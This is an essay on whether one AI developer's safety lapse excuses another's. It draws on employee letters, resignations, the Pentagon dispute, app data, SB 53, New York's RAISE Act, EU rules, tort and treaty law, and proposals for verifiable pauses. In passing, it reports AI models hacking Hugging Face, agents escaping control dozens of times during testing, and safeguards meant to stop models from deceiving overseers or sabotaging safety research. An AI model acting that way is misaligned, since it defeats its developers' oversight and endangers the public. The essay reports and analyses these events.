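The evidence about employees and customers comes directly from AI developers. It consists of open letters, resignations and app downloads rather than experiments, so it can't measure the size of the license effect, but it does show which excuses people accepted and when.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signers warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They wrote that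 society might need to buy time, but that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. The tools would have to let an outside party check that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The signers did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted only the option to pause later.

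The signers accepted competition as an excuse for carrying on. If no company can slow down alone without falling behind, Lab A does nothing wrong by continuing while Lab B does. But they did not accept that companies should have to compete on these terms. A driver in dangerously fast traffic may reasonably keep up, because braking alone could cause a crash, and still campaign for a speed limit. Once the limit is in force, the driver has no excuse for speeding. Similarly, a company that carried on after every other developer had verifiably slowed down could no longer claim it had no choice.

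So the excuse is temporary, and anyone who relies on it should be working for the rules that would end it. It also covers only the pace of AI development, which is what the signers wrote about. They did not suggest that a company may drop its filters or skip a safety report because a rival has done so.

The companies seem to be in a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* points out. Holden Karnofsky had rejected that comparison in February, when he defended Anthropic's new policy. He thought some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a reason to pause too. If he is right, a voluntary pact would fail even if the leaders trusted each other, and only binding rules would work.

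Comments in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the public list of signers, show that the signers did not all agree about what a company should do in the meantime. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that nobody was willing to stop alone. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, thought the United States should not slow down while its competitors advanced. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. The strongest criticism of an employer came from Swante Scholz of Google, who worried that the company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely.

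OpenAI's pause in August and Anthropic's delay in November suggest that Gao's remark was too strong, at least for short delays.

### Was the statement a protest?

Employees who signed the statement were mostly agreeing with their bosses. The signers included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Jared Kaplan, who had argued against unilateral commitments in February. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

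This makes the statement weak evidence that staff were pressuring reluctant employers. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names from the public list. Some may have feared trouble at work, while others may just have wanted privacy.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reproduces an estimate that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff signed the statement, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. The estimate uses rough headcounts from LinkedIn. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously absent. Anthropic's higher share could mean that its employees worry more about AI, or that they found it easier to sign a statement with their chief executive's name on it. Some of the other 90 percent may have disagreed with the statement, but others may never have seen it or may have thought it too mild.

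### Employees who left

Jacob Coxon, who signed in July, announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 7. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote in his announcement that neither company was acting responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

Coxon believed that Anthropic's employees understood the dangers but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as responsible. He asked researchers at AI companies whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway", and urged them not to accept that excuse.

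Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise, however. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He feared that it would, since a company under pressure to race has to cut corners somewhere. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, so he joined after the company withdrew its commitment to pause and can't have been relying on it.

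Other departures are even harder to connect to a broken commitment. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned on February 9, fifteen days before the new policy took effect. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as saying he had repeatedly seen how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions", but he gave no specific reason for leaving.

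By the time OpenAI announced its pause in August, it had lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two others who had led safety or alignment work. Axios does not give their reasons for leaving. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom and was judging from outside the company, thought even more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. If he was right, OpenAI was under pressure to be careful or lose staff, just when Anthropic, its main rival, was arguing that it did not need to pause.

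The clearest complaint about Anthropic's withdrawal of its commitment to pause comes from Shaya Zarkesh, who joined the company in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and left around the end of August 2026. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) lists the commitment among the safety policies that gave way "in the name of competitive pressures". However, Zarkesh stayed for about six months after the withdrawal, and the letter gives at least as much weight to other complaints. They include that Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier itself, and that its hawkish view of competitors and China made cooperation harder.

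### A reason to think badly of rivals

Zarkesh also explains how the competitive excuse can distort a company's judgment. Anthropic justifies staying at the frontier largely by saying that it does not trust anyone else to lead. This gives the company, and the people whose careers depend on it, a reason to keep thinking the worst of OpenAI, because Anthropic's own speed would be harder to defend if OpenAI turned out to be careful. Coxon had similarly described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

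As rivals came to share Anthropic's concerns, Zarkesh found it harder to dismiss the thought that working there had done harm. A license effect would produce this reaction, since the same conduct seemed less excusable once the rivals looked better. This is one person's recollection, but it comes from someone who had to decide whether to stay.

It also suggests that employees may not be good judges of whether a rival has lapsed. They know their own company's safeguards far better than anyone else's, and they hear about competitors mostly from colleagues who share their interests. Zarkesh saw the full extent of this bias only after leaving and talking to people at other developers.

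Zarkesh thinks OpenAI has since given its rivals a reason to trust it more by publishing its models' perplexity losses with no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. These losses measure how well a model predicts text and are normally among a developer's most closely guarded secrets. Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch", but concedes that OpenAI may favor limits based on perplexity because they would suit its competitive position.

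In the letter, Zarkesh also gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for its recent sacrifices, which include moving many researchers to safety work.

### Employees who stayed

Several employees have agreed with much of this criticism without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who had firmly defended Anthropic's first policy, wrote that Coxon was right about how seriously staff take the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He was explaining the companies' behaviour rather than defending it.

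In September, OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He favored voluntary steps and binding rules. Yet on August 28, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy started an internal argument, partly about whether the new policy would work. Karnofsky acknowledged that colleagues had questioned whether a roadmap of safety goals would motivate the company as much as the threat of a delay. Critics also told him that people had chosen jobs because of the old promise. He guessed there was some truth in this, but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen.

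By November, the worry had moved from policies to particular models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, and reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to use such models only internally or stop training new ones altogether.

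Several employees told Mills that their executives no longer grasped how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that the companies would put profits ahead of safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay its releases.

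These employees were asking whether anyone could control the models. That does not depend on what a rival has done, so a developer cannot answer them by pointing to a rival's carelessness.

Anthropic announced its longer training delay six days after the article appeared. The article probably did not cause the announcement, because the spokesperson had already mentioned a delay to a recent model's training when Mills asked for comment. The employees' concerns may have influenced the decision earlier.

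### Who is left to ask

Two dozen sources are very few compared with the roughly 16,000 people who work at the two companies, and a journalist's sources are not a random sample. Former employees who publish letters aren't either, since people who leave for a better salary rarely explain why in public.

Surveying the remaining staff would create the opposite bias. Suppose that 300 of Lab A's 1,000 employees strongly object when it drops its filters, and that 100 of these resign. A survey a month later would find 200 objectors among 900 people, or 22 percent instead of 30, even though nobody had changed their mind. If Lab A then hired 100 people who knew about the missing filters and didn't care, the share would fall to 20 percent.

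Employees' shares add to the bias. Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before they own any of their shares, according to Coxon, who left two months too early. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation, although he still held shares in OpenAI. His former colleagues do have something to gain, and a long pause might cost them a lot. That gives them a reason to find the competitive excuse convincing, even if their opinions are sincere. Criticism from people who still hold shares, like Hubinger and Marks, is somewhat more credible because it goes against their financial interest.

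An anonymous survey could at least remove the fear of retaliation. No published survey appears to have asked the staff of frontier developers whether a rival's breach would excuse their own company's. The 2022 AI Impacts survey, which Nolan cites, covered machine learning researchers in general. The typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. These answers don't show what researchers expected of their employers.

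### The Pentagon dispute

Early in 2026, employees took a harder line on a narrower question. Anthropic was supplying its Claude models to the Pentagon, including for classified work, but its terms prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. After Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation normally meant for companies that a foreign adversary might exploit.

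Anthropic could have excused dropping its limits by arguing that the military would get an AI model without them anyway, since xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI also announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

People disagree about whether OpenAI had given way. Altman said the agreement respected the same two limits. Critics replied that it relied heavily on existing law, which might allow some of the surveillance Anthropic wanted to prevent. A few days later OpenAI announced stronger wording on the surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted the company had rushed the deal.

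Before the deadline, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their companies to refuse the same two uses. They argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that another would give in. This could work only while the companies did not know where the others stood, so the signers made their position public.

In February, employees asked their companies to keep their limits whatever a rival might do, while the signers of July's statement accepted that no company could slow down alone. They probably differed because a company that refuses certain uses loses a contract, whereas one that falls behind at the frontier could lose its whole position. The limits in February were also clear enough for outsiders to see who had kept them. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in March over the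 agreement. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in court against the government.

### Did customers reward Anthropic?

Many consumers immediately sided with Anthropic. Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use, estimated that US downloads of Claude rose 37 percent on February 27 and another 51 percent on February 28, roughly doubling the daily number in two days. Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend. On February 28, the number of people in the US deleting the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent from the day before.

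A 295 percent increase in deletions can still mean that few users deleted the app. If one user in 1,000 normally deletes it on a given day, the increase brings this to about four in 1,000. People can also delete the app and keep their subscription, or reinstall it later. Organizers of a boycott called QuitGPT claimed more than a million participants, but they counted people who had only signed up or shared a message as well as those who had cancelled.

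Download figures alone don't show whether Anthropic gained more than it lost by holding out. Its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, and it would need about 830,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month to bring in that much in a year. The supply-chain label also put further business with military contractors at risk. But the publicity may have attracted corporate customers and recruits whom nobody counted.

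On February 24, three days before it defied the Pentagon, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause. The timing suggests that people who downloaded Claude that weekend weren't rewarding consistency in general. Surveillance and autonomous weapons, the subjects of the promise Anthropic kept, are easier to understand than a revised safety framework, and many people also had political reasons to support a company that President Trump had attacked.

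OpenAI's experience is some evidence that a rival's lapse does not greatly reduce the backlash against a developer. xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms first, and OpenAI still faced a backlash. But xAI had never promised the limits that Anthropic was defending, and most ChatGPT users probably had not heard about its deal. They compared OpenAI with Anthropic, which had just refused to give up those limits despite considerable harm to itself.

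Anthropic's refusal also gave angry customers an alternative to ChatGPT. If it had accepted the Pentagon's terms too, fewer people would have deleted ChatGPT, because the main alternatives would have been no better. Customers who stayed for lack of options might then have looked as if they had forgiven OpenAI. Similarly, an engineer who is upset that Lab A has dropped its filters gains little by moving to Lab B if Lab B dropped them first. A rival's lapse can therefore keep customers and staff from leaving a company even when they do not excuse its conduct.

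Business customers may even favor the less careful company. Zarkesh's other example of a safety policy that gave way to competition is Anthropic's decision to end zero data retention, which it later reversed. Under zero data retention, an AI company does not keep its customers' prompts or the model's answers. This protects trade secrets but leaves the company with less evidence if someone misuses the model. If Zarkesh is right about why Anthropic reversed the decision, the company gave up a safeguard because customers could have switched to a rival that did not insist on keeping their data.

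## Do regulators and courts accept that a rival did it first?

Regulators and courts, which can fine a developer or order it to change its conduct, rarely accept a rival's earlier lapse as a defense, though the lapse can help the developer in other ways. In California, a developer may not break its published framework because a rival broke its own, but it may rewrite the framework for that reason.

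### Rewriting a framework under SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A risk is catastrophic if a single incident, such as a weapons attack that a model helped with, could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

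SB 53 lets a developer choose its own safeguards and change them at any time. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification, but the law sets no standard for what counts as a good one.

Suppose Lab A's framework promises filters and Lab B releases a model without any. If Lab A then releases a model without filters, it violates SB 53, and the law doesn't make Lab B's conduct a defense. Lab A complies if it first deletes the promise and gives Lab B's release as its justification. The law doesn't specify whether Lab A can rely on the new version before publishing it. If it can, the public might not learn that the promise was gone until a month after Lab A's model came out.

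If Lab A's framework had a competitor clause, Lab A would not need to rewrite the framework, because invoking the clause would count as complying. The Attorney General could still enforce the clause's conditions. With a clause like OpenAI's, the state could check for the rigorous confirmation and public acknowledgement that the clause requires. It would have had much less to check under Anthropic's 2024 clause, which set no standard of proof.

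OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate document to satisfy the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is its official framework under SB 53 and contains no competitor clause. If a model's remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI must add safeguards before deploying it. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's newer model can't make OpenAI's look safer. But OpenAI decides how much risk is acceptable, and its evidence can include market analyses and lessons from other deployed models.

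Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. On that account, Anthropic could in February 2026 withdraw its commitment to pause without changing the document that the law required it to follow.

SB 53 does restrict what developers can say about their voluntary policies, because it bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. OpenAI could break this rule if it lowered its safeguards under its voluntary policy and falsely claimed that they were still stronger than a rival's. The rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would probably cover an honest mistake about the rival.

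SB 53 also limits the marginal-risk argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). Lab A can therefore argue that the information was already available in a textbook, but not that it was already available from Lab B's chatbot. Lab A might still argue that its model does not "materially contribute" to an attack that Lab B's model already makes possible. No court appears to have ruled on that argument.

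The law is stricter about late safety reports. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the day it deploys the model. Google, OpenAI and xAI released models without one in 2025, when they had made only voluntary promises. A company that did so now could not defend itself by saying that its rivals had done the same.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework required. Those safeguards were meant to stop a model with High cybersecurity capability from deceiving its overseers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

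Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods (long-range autonomy). The company judged that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but admitted that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on indirect ones. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found nothing ambiguous in them.

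OpenAI defended its reading of its own rules and did not blame a rival, although the release was part of its effort to regain the lead in AI coding. This is probably the better legal strategy, because a company that writes its own rules can argue about what it meant without proving anything about a competitor.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It does not appear to have taken public action over the model since. A fine might not have mattered much. Gallagher compares the $1 million maximum with Anthropic's revenue, then approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, a company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The total fine could be higher, though, if a court found more than one violation.

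SB 53 also does not require anyone outside the company to check whether it followed its framework. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed another gap. SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury or meets one of a few other narrow tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that neither the hack nor the similar accidents at Anthropic and Meta triggered the law.

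On August 21 OpenAI asked California to close the gap by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen security throughout development. The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier.

By August, OpenAI was paying for precautions of this kind, while its rivals could choose not to. A legal requirement would remove that disadvantage. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, argues in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it could also put smaller companies at a disadvantage. He thinks the rules could be a "moat" for OpenAI and still be necessary. They would give OpenAI little protection from smaller competitors at first, because SB 53 exempts smaller companies from its main duties.

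### New York's version

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could not have escaped that ban by editing its own framework. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such ban. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and lets them change it if they publish a justification within 30 days. It also shares SB 53's rule that other foundation models don't count as public sources of information.

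The penalties are somewhat higher than California's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new state office can also add reporting rules, so it could require a developer that cites a competitor to publish its evidence.

The act does not stop a developer from arguing that another person, company or factor "may be responsible" for a harm. If terrorists used only Lab B's model, for example, Lab A can say so. But this provision does not excuse a developer for failing to follow its own framework, which violates the act even if nobody gets hurt.

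### What Europe's Code compares

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public. They can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The Code's Safety and Security chapter treats theft of a model differently from harm caused by using it.

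For theft, the chapter accepts a limited version of the marginal-risk argument. A developer does not have to meet the security commitment for a model if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one. Carelessness at Lab B would not be enough to exempt Lab A. Lab B would have to publish the weights of a better model than Lab A's. The exemption will therefore seldom cover a frontier company's newest model.

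The chapter has no matching exemption from safety measures such as filters, but it does allow less testing and paperwork for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. OpenAI's governance framework cites this rule as a reason not to update a model's safety report. The developer has to know the reference model in detail and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, and a careless competitor's secret model would meet neither condition.

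Developers may still have a way around this, because each proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk and could try to include a comparison with competitors. It is unclear whether the Code allows such a comparison, and a developer that guesses wrong risks a larger fine than in California. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

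### Broken promises as deception

American law prohibited businesses from deceiving the public long before SB 53. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, as ABC News reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

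The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing its models under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

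Competition is part of the complaint's accusation. Bonta's office blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI would therefore be taking a risk by telling the court that it had to keep up with its rivals, because it would be giving the court a motive.

Courts have rejected similar excuses in other industries. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), a company had labelled underwear as merino, a kind of wool, although it contained a lot of cotton. Such labels were common, and retailers knew what they meant. The US Supreme Court still ruled against the company, because the labels misled part of the public and took sales from manufacturers that labelled their goods honestly. By the same reasoning, if Lab A advertises filters it has removed, it wrongs any competitor that kept its own, whatever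 Lab B has done.

A regulator also doesn't have to pursue every offender at once. In *Moog Industries v. Federal Trade Commission* (1958), a company asked for a delay until the Commission had also acted against competitors with similar practices. The Supreme Court left that decision to the Commission. OpenAI might object that models from Anthropic and Meta had also broken into outside systems, but the objection would probably fail. In any case, Bonta said in September that his team was looking "very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

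This excuse has also failed in public nuisance law. In 1884 the California Supreme Court ruled that the state could stop one gold mine from dumping debris into the American River, even though other mines were doing the same.

A company that openly withdraws a promise is in a stronger position than one that secretly breaks it. Anthropic publicly announced its changes in February 2026, so a claim of deception would have to show that its earlier statements were misleading when it made them. A competitor clause could help the company defend against that claim if readers could easily find the clause. A clause in a footnote may not help, because regulators generally don't accept fine print as a correction for a misleading headline.

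A rival's lapse can be a defense if the rival is the one suing. American companies can sue competitors for false advertising, but under the doctrine of unclean hands, a court may refuse to help a plaintiff that has done the same thing. If Lab B exaggerated its safety tests and then sued Lab A for doing the same, Lab A might win on this ground even though it had exaggerated too. The defense rarely works against a government that sues on the public's behalf.

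A rival's conduct might also reduce a penalty. Under California's unfair competition law, a judge can consider any relevant circumstances, including how serious and how willful a violation was. Lab A could argue that it was following the rest of the industry. Neither this law nor SB 53 lists a competitor's lapse as a reason for leniency, so the judge could ignore the argument.

### Negligence when the whole industry is careless

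If someone uses an AI model to injure people, the victims could sue the model's developer for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Courts have not settled how negligence law applies when a criminal misuses a frontier model, so the rules below come from other industries.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for not equipping their tugs with working radios, even though few owners supplied them at the time. Two tugs had lost two coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast in March 1928. Without radios, their captains missed forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Judge Learned Hand wrote that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

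Common practice is still evidence of what is reasonable. If Lab A's four competitors use filters, Lab A will struggle to explain why it doesn't. If none of them do, it has a better argument, but the court can still decide that all five were negligent. That power prevents companies from lowering their industry's legal standard by each relaxing their safeguards to match the others.

The radios were cheap, but a long delay to a frontier model is expensive. In a later case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand suggested that a precaution is required if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose Lab A would lose $200 million by waiting four months for its filters, and releasing the model without them would raise the chance of a $500 billion disaster by 1 in 1,000. The expected harm is $500 million, so Lab A should wait. If most attackers could succeed with Lab B's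 model anyway, Lab A's release might raise the chance by only 1 in 5,000. The expected harm would then be $100 million, and Lab A could argue that waiting was unreasonable.

So Lab A could use the marginal-risk argument in a negligence case to dispute how much the filters reduced the risk. It would have to support its figures with evidence, and nobody can estimate such probabilities with much confidence. If a court accepted the same argument from both labs, the victims might recover nothing.

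In a negligence case, the victim normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. But if two people carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it, each could argue that the house would have burned anyway. American courts generally hold both liable. Similarly, if an attacker used both labs' models and either model alone would have been enough to cause the harm, neither lab should avoid liability by pointing to the other.

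California courts have also helped victims who can't tell which defendant hurt them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The state's Supreme Court held both responsible unless one could prove the pellet wasn't his. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman said that a drug her mother took during pregnancy had given her cancer, but she could not identify which of many manufacturers had made it. The court allowed her to recover from each company in proportion to its market share. With damages of $10 million, a company that had sold 40 percent of the drug would owe $4 million.

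This last rule would be harder to apply to AI. The manufacturers all used the same formula, whereas one model may be much more useful to an attacker than another. Usage logs could also show which model the attacker consulted, so a developer that keeps no logs may lack the evidence that would clear it.

### When international law allows a breach in return

The argument that the other side broke its word first is much stronger in international law. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), if one of two parties to a treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. A breach is material if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, so a late report would not usually be enough.

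A state can also respond to another state's wrong with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal. Under the United Nations' draft articles of 2001, a countermeasure must be aimed at the wrongdoer and proportionate to the injury. The injured state normally has to demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, and it must stop once the other state complies.

In 1997 the International Court of Justice applied these limits to a dispute over a treaty between Hungary and Czechoslovakia to build a joint system of dams on the Danube. Hungary had abandoned its part of the work in 1989, and Czechoslovakia then built its own version, which diverted most of the river's water. The court ruled that Hungary had broken the treaty first, but that the diversion was still illegal because it was out of proportion to the injury Czechoslovakia had suffered.

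A state must keep some treaty obligations even after the other side breaches the treaty. Under Article 60(5) of the Vienna Convention, these include provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect people, especially bans on reprisals against them. Prisoners of war, for example, should not suffer for a breach they did not commit.

If these rules applied to companies, Lab A's filters would most resemble the humanitarian provisions, because they protect people who had no part in Lab B's decision. A lawful countermeasure would be more like Lab A withholding a promised discount from Lab B until Lab B restored its filters.

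### Bills before Congress

Congress could replace the state laws with a single national rule. Under a proposal OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", federal law would adopt the requirements of SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, and then override the state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). If Congress copied those requirements closely, a developer could still cite a rival's lapse when it rewrote its framework.

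Anthropic circulated its own draft legislation privately in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. The Next Web reported that the draft would let the government block a model only after persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This might give developers a new use for the marginal-risk argument: they could tell the court that a rival's model had already created the danger, so blocking theirs would achieve little. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. They also objected to a passage that would override some state laws. Anthropic said the passage was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

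A stricter proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal testing program before release, or face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The duty would apply whatever competitors did, and a developer could not remove it by revising its own safety policy.

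In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws but, as Gallagher points out, proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress followed the recommendations, a developer could break its safety framework, as well as rewrite it, without violating any US AI safety law. The public would have to rely on general laws, such as those on deception and negligence.

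## What would keep a safety norm in force after one developer breaks it?

If Lab B drops its filters, the norm survives only if Lab B loses more than it gains from the breach and the other developers can bear the disadvantage of keeping their own promises in the meantime. Matching the breach rarely achieves either. Other remedies might, and by late 2026 developers and governments were working on most of them. Few have been tested by a frontier developer's open breach, so much of the evidence comes from other industries.

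### What outsiders can check

Nobody can penalize a breach without knowing about it. Outsiders can already check some promises. An evaluator can put thousands of dangerous questions to Lab B's public chatbot and count how many it answers, and anyone can see whether Lab B published its safety report by the day of release. But outsiders can't see the models Lab B uses only internally, how closely it monitors its agents, or whether it really stopped a training run.

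Training runs are the main difficulty for a joint pause. Quartz reported that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a way for developers and governments to slow down or pause together. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, argued that a pause by one company would only change who led the field. They thought a slowdown would be credible only if several well-funded developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions and each could verify that the others had stopped.

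Clark took some encouragement from the history of nuclear diplomacy, but Anthropic admitted that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". The chips that train a model can also serve customers, so a busy data center doesn't prove that its owner has broken a pact. Cheating is also very tempting, because a company that secretly kept training might take the lead.

People inside a company can see much more than outsiders can. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down. These evaluators would work inside the company, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's employees. They would check safety practices, report incidents and assess how the company trains its models.

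Banking also shows that access isn't enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from its Federal Reserve supervisors, who had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have even less power because they are there by agreement with the companies.

Nobody can yet verify a pause across the whole industry, let alone in China. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways to verify one.

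### Perplexity as a common measure

A pact also needs a clear stopping point. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, OpenAI's Pachocki (2026) proposed a way to set one. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a piece of text) after pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers usually quote its logarithm, the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

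OpenAI measured a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37 percent (e^−0.99). OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or a probability of about 47 percent, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief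 scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

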